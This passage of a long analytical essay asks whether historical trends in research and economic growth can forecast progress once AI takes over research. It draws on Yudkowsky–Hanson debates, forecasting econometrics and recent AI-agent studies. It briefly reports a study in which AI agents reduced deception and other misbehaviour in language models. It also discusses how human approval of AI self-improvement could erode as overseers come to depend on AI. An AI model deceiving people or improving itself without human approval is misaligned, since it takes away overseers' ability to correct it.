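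Jaffe and Sherburn, however, chose the problems and designed them to be easy to check and quick to give feedback, so the models had to find good experiments but not good questions. The models' efficiency improved at an accelerating rate, but the quality of their final results grew steadily, doubling about every 15 months from 2023 to 2026.

AI won even more clearly on problems of this kind in Anthropic's study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception. Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The agents' methods also worked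 on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

The agents had the advantage of testing and revising their methods many times, and eight hours is a short time for a person to work on a research problem. The agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas than when they started from their own. This result got less attention, but it is more relevant to whether people are necessary, because that depends on whether adding people improves on the machine alone, as with Vinge's chess teams.

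When AI has to propose research without testing it, its ideas seem weaker than those of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply found opportunities that researchers missed. The experts also rated the AI proposals below the human ideas, with the largest gap in their chances of success. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human ideas had already worked well enough to publish.

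The studies suggest that AI's judgement is best where it can check its guesses cheaply. A researcher who can run 500 experiments in a morning does not need to know in advance which one will work. In the production function, quick and cheap experiments can substitute for judgement, so a shortage of human taste becomes a shortage of computing power. Human judgement is more likely to be a bottleneck where a trial takes five years, or where researchers do not agree on what would count as success. Even there, the evidence shows only that the models of 2026 have worse judgement than experienced people, and Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

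### Working at the pace of slower organisations

In the 1998 exchange with Vinge, the philosopher Max More argued that people would slow machines down even if no research task required a human. He accepted that superintelligence was possible but denied that it would transform the world overnight. Machines that thought like people, only faster, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change anything in the outside world. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he concluded that a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

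Human and machine researchers alike must wait for experiments, so only the delays caused by organisations could give people a lasting role. If an organisation is slow because its staff are slow, others can often bypass or automate it. For example, an automated laboratory might order chemicals from a supplier whose sales team takes three days to answer. The laboratory can switch to a supplier whose software answers in a second. If enough customers do the same, the first supplier will have to automate its sales team or lose the business. More was thinking of a world with one or a few superintelligences, where everyone else stayed slow. If machines can staff the other organisations as well, there may be few slow ones left to wait for.

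AI research is unusually easy to separate from slower organisations because much of it happens on computers inside one company. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Such a company could use each new model to build the next without waiting for customers to adopt it. But it would still need to pay for its chips. One startup founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because AI companies have to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and investors want to see growing revenue.

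More's argument is therefore stronger where a company cannot avoid the slow organisation. A company cannot choose a faster electricity network if only one serves its area, and it cannot automate its investors or the local planning office. People in those positions could delay research for years, but they would not be doing the research.

### Human control by law or choice

People may also keep a role in research because they insist on one. Unlike all the others, this reason does not depend on AI being bad at anything. A hospital could require a human ethics committee to approve every trial long after AI had become better than people at designing trials and spotting their risks.

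Some people want such control over AI research. Field and colleagues cite an international statement from Beijing that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. According to *DW11's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. Their request suggests that the signatories do not think anyone can set the pace yet.

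Vinge objected that competition would defeat any ban. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed raised more practical difficulties. A precise rule, such as a limit on a benchmark score, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one, such as a ban on "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to apply. Checking that companies and governments comply could also be very difficult. The interviewees disagreed about whether fixed limits were a good idea, though almost all favoured making companies disclose more about their work. Disclosure would help governments decide when to step in, but would not by itself give anyone a say in what AI researchers do next.

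The bottleneck arithmetic understates how much influence the power to approve research can give people. Suppose an official has to approve each three-month training run and takes one day to do it. The approval adds about 1% to the project's length, so replacing the official with a machine that decides instantly would barely change the pace. But the official can also refuse, and one refusal can end a line of research. That can give the official a large influence over which research gets done, despite having almost no effect on its speed.

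Choosing a direction for research also depends partly on what people want. An AI might be far better than any doctor at estimating how many lives a malaria vaccine or a dementia treatment would save, but that would not settle which one a country should fund first. Citizens could reasonably keep such choices for themselves even if machines did all the research. But the more they relied on machines for advice, the less difference their own choices would make.

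That dependence could grow even under a strict approval rule. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something is wrong. The first officials to approve training runs might be former researchers who had designed them. Their successors might never have worked on one, and would have to rely on an AI to explain what they were approving.

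## When a trend survives a change in its causes

A trend can continue after some of its causes are replaced, as Moore's law has after the replacement of each technology behind it. Premise 5 therefore goes too far in implying that nobody can rely on a trend once its causes have been replaced. If AI takes over research, long records of how fast science and technology improved under human researchers might still help forecasters, but it is hard to know in advance which causes a trend depends on.

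Trygve Haavelmo used a car to illustrate the problem in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Someone drives the car along a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The resulting chart may be accurate enough to drive at any chosen speed. But it doesn't show how the car works, and it may become inaccurate as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after such a change, so in Haavelmo's terms they have a high degree of autonomy, while the chart has very little.

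A trend fitted to outcomes is like the pedal chart. Moore's law, for example, relates the number of components on a chip to the date. A model of the causes instead relates that number to what improves chips, such as engineers' work, spending and the physics of small devices. A structural break is a change in the process that produces the data, after which relationships fitted to earlier data no longer hold. Installing a new engine would be a structural break for the pedal chart, but the laws of friction would still hold.

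Haavelmo also distinguished between a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, and its factual influence, which is how much it contributed to the variation in a particular set of data. A factor that never varied has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. Neurons have worked at the same speed throughout the history of computing, so the record of chip improvements cannot show how much the speed of human thought matters.

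### Moore's law with faster designers

In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was willing to extend Moore's law to 2015, but he objected to Kurzweil extending it well past the arrival of superhuman AI. He argued that human thought had been one of the main causes of the trend, and that superhuman AI would change that cause. If designers came to think a million times faster than people, ten calendar years would contain ten million years of thought, yet on the old curve, with speed doubling every 18 months, chips would become only about 100 times faster.

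Yudkowsky concluded that progress ought to speed up, but declined to say by how much. He called this kind of reasoning the "weak inside view", weak because it gives a direction but no numbers. An inside view forecasts from the causes at work in a particular case, while an outside view forecasts from the record of similar past cases. He trusted the weak inside view over an extrapolated curve only if it reached a deeper level of causes and the arguments were heavily one-sided.

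Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, gave a simple example of how large the speed-up could be if AIs took over research on the computers they run on. If computing speed doubles every two years with human designers, five doublings take ten years. If AIs are the designers and each doubling of chip speed also doubles their speed, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. Five doublings then take about 3.9 years, and the total never exceeds four years, however many more follow.

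| Who designs the chips | Years for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, as in the past | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 |
| AI that speeds up with the chips | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 3.9 |
| The same AI, if problems get harder as they have in the past | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38, 0.22 | 4.4 |
| The same AI, if half the original work cannot be sped up | 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.13, 1.06 | 6.9 |

Yudkowsky gave a more general version in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Let $y$ be the number of years that the designers have experienced, and let $R(y)$ be the chip speed they have reached by then. While the designers are human, each year they experience is a calendar year, so the historical record fits a curve drawn against the calendar exactly as well as one drawn against thinking time. The two come apart when the designers run on their own chips, because each calendar year then contains as many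 years of experience as the chips can supply:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=R(y)$$

If $R$ grows exponentially, $y$ becomes infinite at a finite date. With a two-year doubling time, that happens after 2.9 years, sooner than in the table because the designers benefit from each improvement at once instead of waiting for the next full doubling. Infinite computing is physically impossible, so $R$ must eventually stop growing exponentially. The same equation also applies to a pause in progress. If chips stopped improving for ten years of the designers' time just after the fifth doubling, when the designers were 32 times faster, the pause would last less than four calendar months.

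The 3.9-year figure requires everything the designers depend on to speed up with them. Yudkowsky imagined brain emulations of the engineers and everyone else on Earth, so that customers and investors kept pace. He gave them robots whose hands and sensors improved as fast as the chips, and assumed that physical limits were still far away. He himself called this "not the tiniest bit realistic". Hanson replied in the comments that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models usually include.

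The last row of the table relaxes one of these assumptions. Suppose that half of the original two years is spent building and running factories, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. The time per doubling then falls towards one year and stays there, so Moore's law would continue at about twice its old pace. A forecaster would need to know how much of the doubling time factory work takes to say where between 3.9 and ten years the true figure lies.

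### Computers already help to design chips

One reader answered Yudkowsky much as Hanson had answered Vinge in 1998. The reader argued that engineers had handed more and more of chip design to computers, but their problems had also become harder, so the doubling time had not shortened. The reader admitted that this explanation came only in hindsight, but thought that this strengthened the case, because someone reasoning from causes in 1970 might well have forecast an acceleration that never came, while extending the trend line would have given the right forecast.

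This is a better objection than a general appeal to diminishing returns because it describes a change in the causes of this particular trend. Its relevance to AI designers depends on how much computers' speed had affected the pace of the work. Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. But if emulated engineers received chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times faster, so the feedback from faster chips to faster chip design would be much stronger than it is for human engineers.

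A former Intel employee, who had run an AI laboratory in the company's process engineering group, thought Yudkowsky's guess was wrong. Designers use physically realistic simulations to find what limits a chip's speed, and the available computing power usually limits how good those simulations are. The employee estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Cycles had stayed about the same length only because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Yudkowsky said he had not known how much chip makers depended on such simulations.

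The same employee was less sure about manufacturing, where engineers learn to make components smaller. That work requires many physical experiments, most of which would not go any faster. So even on the employee's figures, a huge increase in computing power might do little to raise the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which is the quantity Moore's law describes.

If this is right, the steady trend is weak evidence about what would happen if AI replaced the engineers entirely. Computers took over parts of the work while people and factories continued to limit the rest. Under those conditions, we would expect a steady trend whether or not engineers' speed sets the pace. If AI replaced the last human designers, we would expect different trends in the two cases. The factories would remain, however, and the industry's history gives good reason to take that limit seriously.

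The other part of the objection, that problems become harder, is easier to estimate. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort, which, spread over the 21 doublings in that period, means each doubling took about 15% more effort than the one before. Designers who become twice as fast with every doubling supply 100% more. Each doubling then takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, which gives the 4.4 years in the table. Unless the difficulty of improving chips rises much faster than it has so far, it will not keep progress to the old trend.

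A trend might survive a change in its causes because customers set its pace. Yudkowsky suggested in the same discussion that Intel may spend just enough on research to achieve a certain percentage improvement, because its customers would not pay enough for more. If so, a company with AI designers could use them to cut costs and keep releasing new chips on the old schedule.

### How often causes beat the curve

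Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which some people had extended a curve across a change in its causes while others had reasoned from the causes instead. The history of computing contains one. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) compared the cost of calculation by hand, by mechanical calculator and by electronic computer. Until the 1940s, productivity improved by about 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. The trend most likely broke in 1944, as electronic machines arrived. The cost of a calculation then halved about every 1.9 years until 1980, and about every 1.1 years after that.

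Someone who extended the old trend in 1945 would have expected computing to become about three times cheaper by 1980, but on Nordhaus's figures it became roughly 400,000 times cheaper. A forecaster who knew that electronic switches have no moving parts could have predicted faster progress, but would have had little basis for predicting a gain close to that size.

The later changes from valves to transistors, and from single transistors to integrated circuits, caused no comparable break. One plausible explanation, though offered in hindsight, is that electronics removed the fingers and gears that had limited the speed of calculation, whereas transistors improved on valves, which were already electronic. Even so, Kurzweil's smooth curves are hard to find in the data, because the halving time was about three years between 1975 and 1985 and less than one year in the following decade.

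A single case chosen because the trend broke cannot show how often reasoning from causes succeeds. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) tested such reasoning on 126 economic and population series. They judged which way the known causes were pushing each series and compared this with its recent trend. In 20 series, the trend ran against the causes. For these, the typical error six years ahead was 40% smaller when forecasting no change than when using a standard extrapolation. The result was similar in four further sets of data, which included US Navy staffing and epidemics in China. Where the trend and the causes agreed, extrapolation produced errors about half as large as forecasting no change did.

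In *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (2001) made 671 forecasts by extending trends that conflicted with the causes. The actual figure differed from the forecast in the direction of the causes in 81% of cases overall, and in 89% of cases at six years ahead. This result is more impressive because the researchers often knew little about a series beyond its title, such as the production of cement in Turkey. However, the forecasts came from only 20 series and were not independent of one another.

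This is close to the track record that Yudkowsky wanted, because it tests whether a rough knowledge of causes gets the direction right. But most of the conflicts involved a series that was falling when its causes should have made it rise, or the reverse. Chip performance is already rising, and faster designers would make it rise more steeply, so a forecaster would have to apply the method to the growth rate rather than to performance itself. Armstrong and Collopy also classified the causes as unknown when they pushed in opposite directions and neither direction clearly dominated. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, called such series complex and proposed breaking them into parts. Progress in chips is complex too, since faster designers would raise the growth rate and harder problems would lower it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the size of each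 effect as well as its direction, as with the 15% and the 100%.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued that an accurate relationship can fail as soon as somebody relies on it. Their argument concerns the Phillips curve, named after an economist who found in 1958 that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded from this pattern that governments could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

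Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained how the pattern could be real and the policy could still fail. A business that sees its own price rise cannot tell at first whether its product has become more popular or all prices are rising. It therefore produces more whenever inflation is higher than it expected. In simplified form,

$$\text{output above normal}=b\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation})$$

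Suppose that $b$ is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. In a year when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist who plots many such years will find a reliable line, which implies that 6% inflation would raise output to 2% above normal. If the government then makes 6% inflation its permanent policy, businesses come to expect 6%, the difference in the brackets falls to zero, and output returns to normal. The line fit the past only because people had expected 2%.

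Lucas argued that econometric models consist of people's rules for making decisions, and that people change those rules when policy changes. He therefore objected to using the models to predict the long-run effects of a new policy. He accepted that economists forecast well over short periods, because they kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors.

Later evidence suggests that such changes in behaviour are real but not always quick. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data, and found that the equations for wages shifted greatly when the behaviour of inflation changed, notably when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*,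 Blanchard found little sign that the sharp change in US monetary policy in October 1979 directly shifted the Phillips curve before 1982, although it did affect the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates.

Lucas wrote about how the same people respond to new rules. His remedy was to rebuild a forecast from things that a new policy leaves alone, such as businesses' wish for profit or households' wish to spread their spending over time. This would be harder if AI replaced researchers, because the researchers themselves would be different. For example, an economist who understood why scientists compete for a research prize might predict the effect of doubling it, but that knowledge would not help if the new researchers had no use for money. In a footnote, Lucas set aside changes that come from new technology as a different source of instability. His critique therefore supports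 premise 5 only by analogy, in that it shows that a forecast that fits the past well can still fail when the underlying causes change.

Trends in human research could break before AI replaces anyone, because people may act on forecasts that it will. If students expect AI to do most research within a few years, fewer of them may train as scientists. A company that planned a factory on the assumption that chips would improve at the usual pace may likewise postpone it.

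### Why forecasts fail

The econometrician David Hendry doubted that changes in behaviour of the sort Lucas described explain most failed forecasts. His paper *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000) separated the possible sources of error in a standard forecasting model, including a badly chosen model, poor estimates, inaccurate data, and changes in how the variables affect one another. Most of these make forecasts less precise without pushing them consistently in one direction. The main cause of large, systematic failures is an unexpected shift in the underlying averages, such as the average growth rate.

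Hendry used a simulation to show how little changes in the relationships between variables can matter for forecasting if the averages stay the same. In an artificial economy with two variables and 120 observations, he reversed the sign of nearly all the variables' effects on each other halfway through, but kept their averages constant. Statistical tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time, although small shifts in the averages are easy to detect. An economist who used the fitted model to predict the effects of a policy could still easily have got the direction wrong. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, agreed about what causes forecast failure and illustrated ways of coping with it on British growth and unemployment during the recession that followed the financial crisis.

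These findings count against premise 5 as stated. If AI took over a field and the average pace of progress happened to stay the same, the old trend would keep giving good forecasts even though its causes had completely changed. A forecaster who knew everything about the new researchers except their effect on the average pace would still struggle to predict progress.

Hendry also found that simple rules can beat models of the causes just after a break. Suppose a field has improved by 4% a year for decades and suddenly starts to improve by 20% a year. A model with the old average built in keeps forecasting about 4%, and is wrong by 16 percentage points every year until someone revises it. The rule "next year's growth will equal this year's" is wrong by 16 points once, and then correct. In quiet periods the rule does worse than the model, because it carries each year's random fluctuation into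 the next year's forecast.

Hendry's practical example is a study of the forecasting model used by Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. Over a single stretch of 12 quarters, the bank's model did well and a simple rule of this kind did worst. The researchers also split the same period into three parts and made new forecasts at the start of each. More of these forecasts began just after a break, and the simple rule came first more often than any other method.

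A rule that adapts quickly would be useful if AI caused a single jump in the pace of research, because it wouldn't require understanding the AI. It would do less well if progress kept accelerating. In the example with doublings of 2, 1 and 0.5 years, a forecaster who expects each doubling to take as long as the last will always predict twice the actual time. Annual figures would be almost useless, because they would show one doubling in the first two years, one in the third, and all the others in the fourth. The forecaster could instead assume that each interval will be half the previous one, but that would be a new trend with only a few observations behind it.

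No such rule can predict the first jump either, because it adjusts only after a break has caused forecast errors. A forecaster needs some knowledge of the causes to say anything beforehand about how research would change after a takeoff. Hendry argued that causal models remain useful here even if they forecast badly, because the shift that ruins a forecast may be unrelated to the effect of a policy. A model that failed to predict a jump in the pace of AI research might still be right that halving the supply of chips would slow that research by a third.

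### When a trend remains usable

Premise 5 is true of a trend if AI replaces the causes that set its pace and works at a different speed, but false if something else set the pace. For example, a cancer trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whoever designs it, so forecasters could keep using that minimum as long as regulators required the same evidence.

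Some trends become more reliable when measured against something other than time. In Yudkowsky's model, the curve plotted against calendar time changes as soon as the designers speed up, but the curve plotted against their thinking time stays the same. A forecaster could similarly measure how much a technology improves with each doubling of research effort, then estimate how much effort AI will supply. In Haavelmo's terms, the relationship between effort and improvement has more autonomy than the trend over time. One reason to expect it to last is Thorstad's remark that good ideas become scarce because of the problems, not the researchers.

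| Trend | It remains usable after AI takes over research if |
|---|---|
| Components per chip, by year | factories or customers were setting the pace, not engineers |
| Components per chip, by amount of research effort | chips are still far from physical limits, and AI researchers are more numerous or faster but not much better |
| Minimum length of a five-year survival trial | regulators still want evidence from patients |
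| Discoveries, by number of human scientists | some part of research still needs a human scientist |
| Share of income that countries spend on research | people still control the money and respond to the same incentives |

The forecast's time horizon also matters. While AI takes over gradually, a forecaster who refits the trend every month may do well for the next few months without knowing which of these conditions hold. They should have much less confidence in a figure for ten years ahead, and none if the period includes a takeoff that might last weeks.

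A trend that stops holding can sometimes still serve as a minimum forecast. If every known cause of the change is likely to speed up progress, a planner could reasonably prepare for at least as much progress as the old curve predicts. This depends on the new researchers, or the people who direct them, still wanting what the curve measures. An AI with no competitors, for example, might have little reason to keep improving its chips at the old rate.

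The condition in the second row of the table, that AI researchers are not much better than human ones, may be the hardest to meet. If AI researchers were as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, no number of human researcher-years would equal their work. The history of chips includes no change of that size, so a forecaster looking for a precedent would need a much longer record, such as the growth of the whole economy, which Hanson used.

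## Whether the long history of economic growth is a guide

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided a record of about two million years into growth modes, long eras in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the last, so nobody could have predicted the pace of a new mode by extending the old one. Hanson therefore looked for a pattern in the jumps between modes. If the jumps were alike, a forecaster could say something about the next era without knowing what would drive it.

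### From three growth modes to a fourth

Nobody measured world output until recently, so Hanson used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had made from population. For most of history people lived near subsistence and extra food mainly led to more people, so population is a reasonable guide to output. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million by 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

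He assumed that each mode would grow exponentially if left to itself, and joined an old mode to a new one with a constant-elasticity formula like the one for research inputs, but without weights:

$$\text{output}=(x^{a}+y^{a})^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ is the output of the new one. If $a$ is 1, total output is their sum. If $a$ is very large, total output equals whichever is larger, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new. If $a$ is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. Hanson chose the starting levels, doubling times and values of $a$ that best fit the data.

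| What grew | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The first row, which isn't an economy, is included because a hunting economy couldn't begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. The change from hunting to farming was sharp ($a$ = 2.4), perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry has been very gradual ($a$ = 0.094), because better farming freed workers for factories and industry improved farming. This is why industry becomes dominant as late as 2020 in Hanson's model. The 6.3 years is the doubling time that growth would approach once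 the change was complete. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

To forecast the next mode, he assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the three in the table. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

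The date of the change was harder to estimate. World output had doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It had already doubled more times under industry than under either, so by that measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Measuring how much each mode's own contribution had grown gave 2067 or 2075 instead.

These forecasts assume that a faster mode is possible, and that whatever determined the size of the earlier jumps will determine the size of the next one. Hanson suggested that jumps might happen because a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, and may exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. The economy later grew as fast as the journals.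 Computer hardware, which doubled every one or two years, could be a similar early sign. But Hanson noted that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so most early signs would be false alarms.

### A single accelerating curve

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of separate eras. In the simplest version, the growth rate depends on the size of the population or economy, $y$:

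$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}=s\,y^{B}$$

If $B$ is zero, growth is steady. If $B$ is above zero, growth gets faster as $y$ gets larger, and $y$ reaches infinity at a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. The 1960 model in which population reached infinity in 2026 was hyperbolic. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues built it and named the exact day, Friday 13 November, apparently as a joke.

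The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the curve in 1993. If the population doubles, twice as many people have ideas, so technology improves twice as fast. Better technology produces more food, and while people live near subsistence, more food supports more people. The population therefore also grows twice as fast, which makes $B$ equal to 1. Kremer estimated $B$ at 1.22 from population data up to 1960.

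Roodman (2020) used a small example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* to show why the same thing can happen to output. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output. Doubling the technology doubles output again, because everyone can use a new idea at once, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows from 2 units to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up even though people reinvest the same share of output.

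In a companion paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman fitted a version of the curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The best-fitting value of $B$ was 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance that growth would never explode was about 1 in $10^{69}$. That probability accounts for random shocks but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and he took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output in the model collapsed instead of exploding.

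The model's errors also follow a pattern. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated what might happen next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Similar tests underestimated output in 1870 and 1913 but have overestimated it since 1990. This shift means the model is missing something that happened in between.

The most likely reason growth stopped accelerating is the fall in birth rates. Kremer's loop depends on richer people having more children, but in the last century they had fewer. Women worldwide had an average of almost five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2020. Output kept growing, but the number of people who might have ideas no longer grew to match. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that this explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income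 per person in leading countries over the last 150 years.

It also explains why some economists expect AI to make growth accelerate again. If AI can do people's work, including research, a richer economy can add workers by building computers, whether or not people have more children. All the inputs would then grow with output again, as in Roodman's example. This would count against the claim that past human trends can't be used to forecast after a takeoff, because replacing human researchers would make the old trend of accelerating growth fit better than it has for decades.

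However, only the shape of the curve would return. Its old speed reflected a world in which a new worker took perhaps fifteen years to raise and ideas travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Companies can build computers much faster than that and copy software to them in minutes, so the old value of $s$ would probably be far too low, and $B$ might change too.

### What ancient data can settle

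Whether growth came in jumps or along a curve depends largely on what happened between the start of farming and about 1700, since everyone agrees that growth sped up afterwards. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the curve to population data up to 1700, $B$ could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data are consistent with steady growth, but Garfinkel thought they were too poor for even that result to count for much.

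Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued for continuous acceleration in *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), replied with an example of how fragile the evidence for acceleration is. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before that. It clearly didn't, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is wrong and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite plausible, and the evidence for acceleration disappears.

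Christiano accepted that the early data were unreliable but still preferred the curve, because it has fewer adjustable numbers than a series of modes and because the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries rather than switching from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a one-off change could easily take a few centuries. Farming economies depended on muscles, wood, wind and water for energy, and economic historians generally describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with that kind of economy. It was also very local, with Britain producing a large share of the key inventions while China, with something like 30 times as many people, made little technological progress. That is hard to explain if population size mattered most.

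Randomness could explain some of this. Roodman simulated 20 histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one, growth took off before 3000 BC, while in others it had not taken off by AD 5000. But the model treats the world as a single economy, so it cannot explain why the takeoff happened in Britain.

Hanson's modes rest on equally weak data. A commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that genetic studies estimate effective population size, a measure of inherited diversity that can fall while the number of people rises. Hanson's figure of 10,000 people two million years ago came from genetic evidence, so his doubling time for the hunting mode may be wrong, which would change two of the three speed-ups in the table.

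The dispute matters less to a forecaster than its length suggests. Garfinkel favoured a one-off transition, but reasoned that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. Roodman observed that Hanson's growth modes also lead to a singularity if the series continues. If the economy doubled every two weeks, a mode lasting nine doublings would end in about four months, and a further 150-fold speed-up would make the economy double every couple of hours in the next mode.

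### The dispute over reference classes

In 2008 Hanson presented his growth modes as an outside view of the singularity. He put the next transition in the same class as the transitions to farming and industry, and expected people to object that this time was different. He wrote that people usually defend inside views "via reasons why the current case is exceptional", as investors had during the dotcom boom.

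Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He agreed that outside views, which base predictions on how similar cases turned out, work well for homework. In one experiment, students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they had usually finished similar work. Past essays are a good guide to the next one because the tasks are so similar. Self-improving AI might differ from farming much more than farming differed from industry, and then those earlier changes would be a poor guide to its effects.

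Yudkowsky also complained that people choose the reference class that suits them. A contributor to the forum LessWrong had grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly been right 0% of the time. Yudkowsky could instead group it with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and conclude that anyone who expected things to continue roughly as before would look foolish. He called this "reference class tennis", and preferred to reason from causes even if he could then predict only the direction of change.

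In the comments, Hanson objected that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differ by degree, with outside views using categories that have proved useful elsewhere and inside views relying on longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes. He wanted Yudkowsky to show that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had a good record as categories for forecasting. Yudkowsky suggested setting the labels aside and asking how much could be learned about AI from the bare facts about farming, which he thought was very little.

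Hanson's warning is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that a case is exceptional, but it cannot show that a particular claim is false. Here the cases may not belong together, because people with essentially the same kind of brain had made all known technological progress, as Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The farmers and factory workers in Hanson's table had the same brains as the hunters, so the two comparable jumps, to farming and to industry, happened without new minds. A new kind of mind appears only in the hunting row, where the speed-up compares the growth of an economy with the growth of animals' brains. Hanson himself said that these were not directly comparable.

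Hanson's answer was that he expected the next mode to come from brain emulations, which would mainly change how quickly an economy could add skilled workers. That makes the comparison with farming and industry more reasonable. Yudkowsky thought that faster and better-designed minds would matter much more than extra copies, and that Hanson's estimates would therefore be too low. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean it is negligible. The comparison is weaker if AI researchers turn out to be much better than human ones, not just more numerous.

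### Whether, when and by how much

Even if all three of Hanson's speed-ups are the same kind of event as the next one, they give a much less precise forecast than "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" suggests. When four values come from the same source in random order, the last is the highest or lowest half the time. So on Hanson's assumption, the next speed-up would have a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the previous three.

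The choice of formula matters even more. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well and gave possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years. His other estimates varied too. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years, while the abstract of a later version of his paper said that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. His causal economic model of machine workers gave 18 months.

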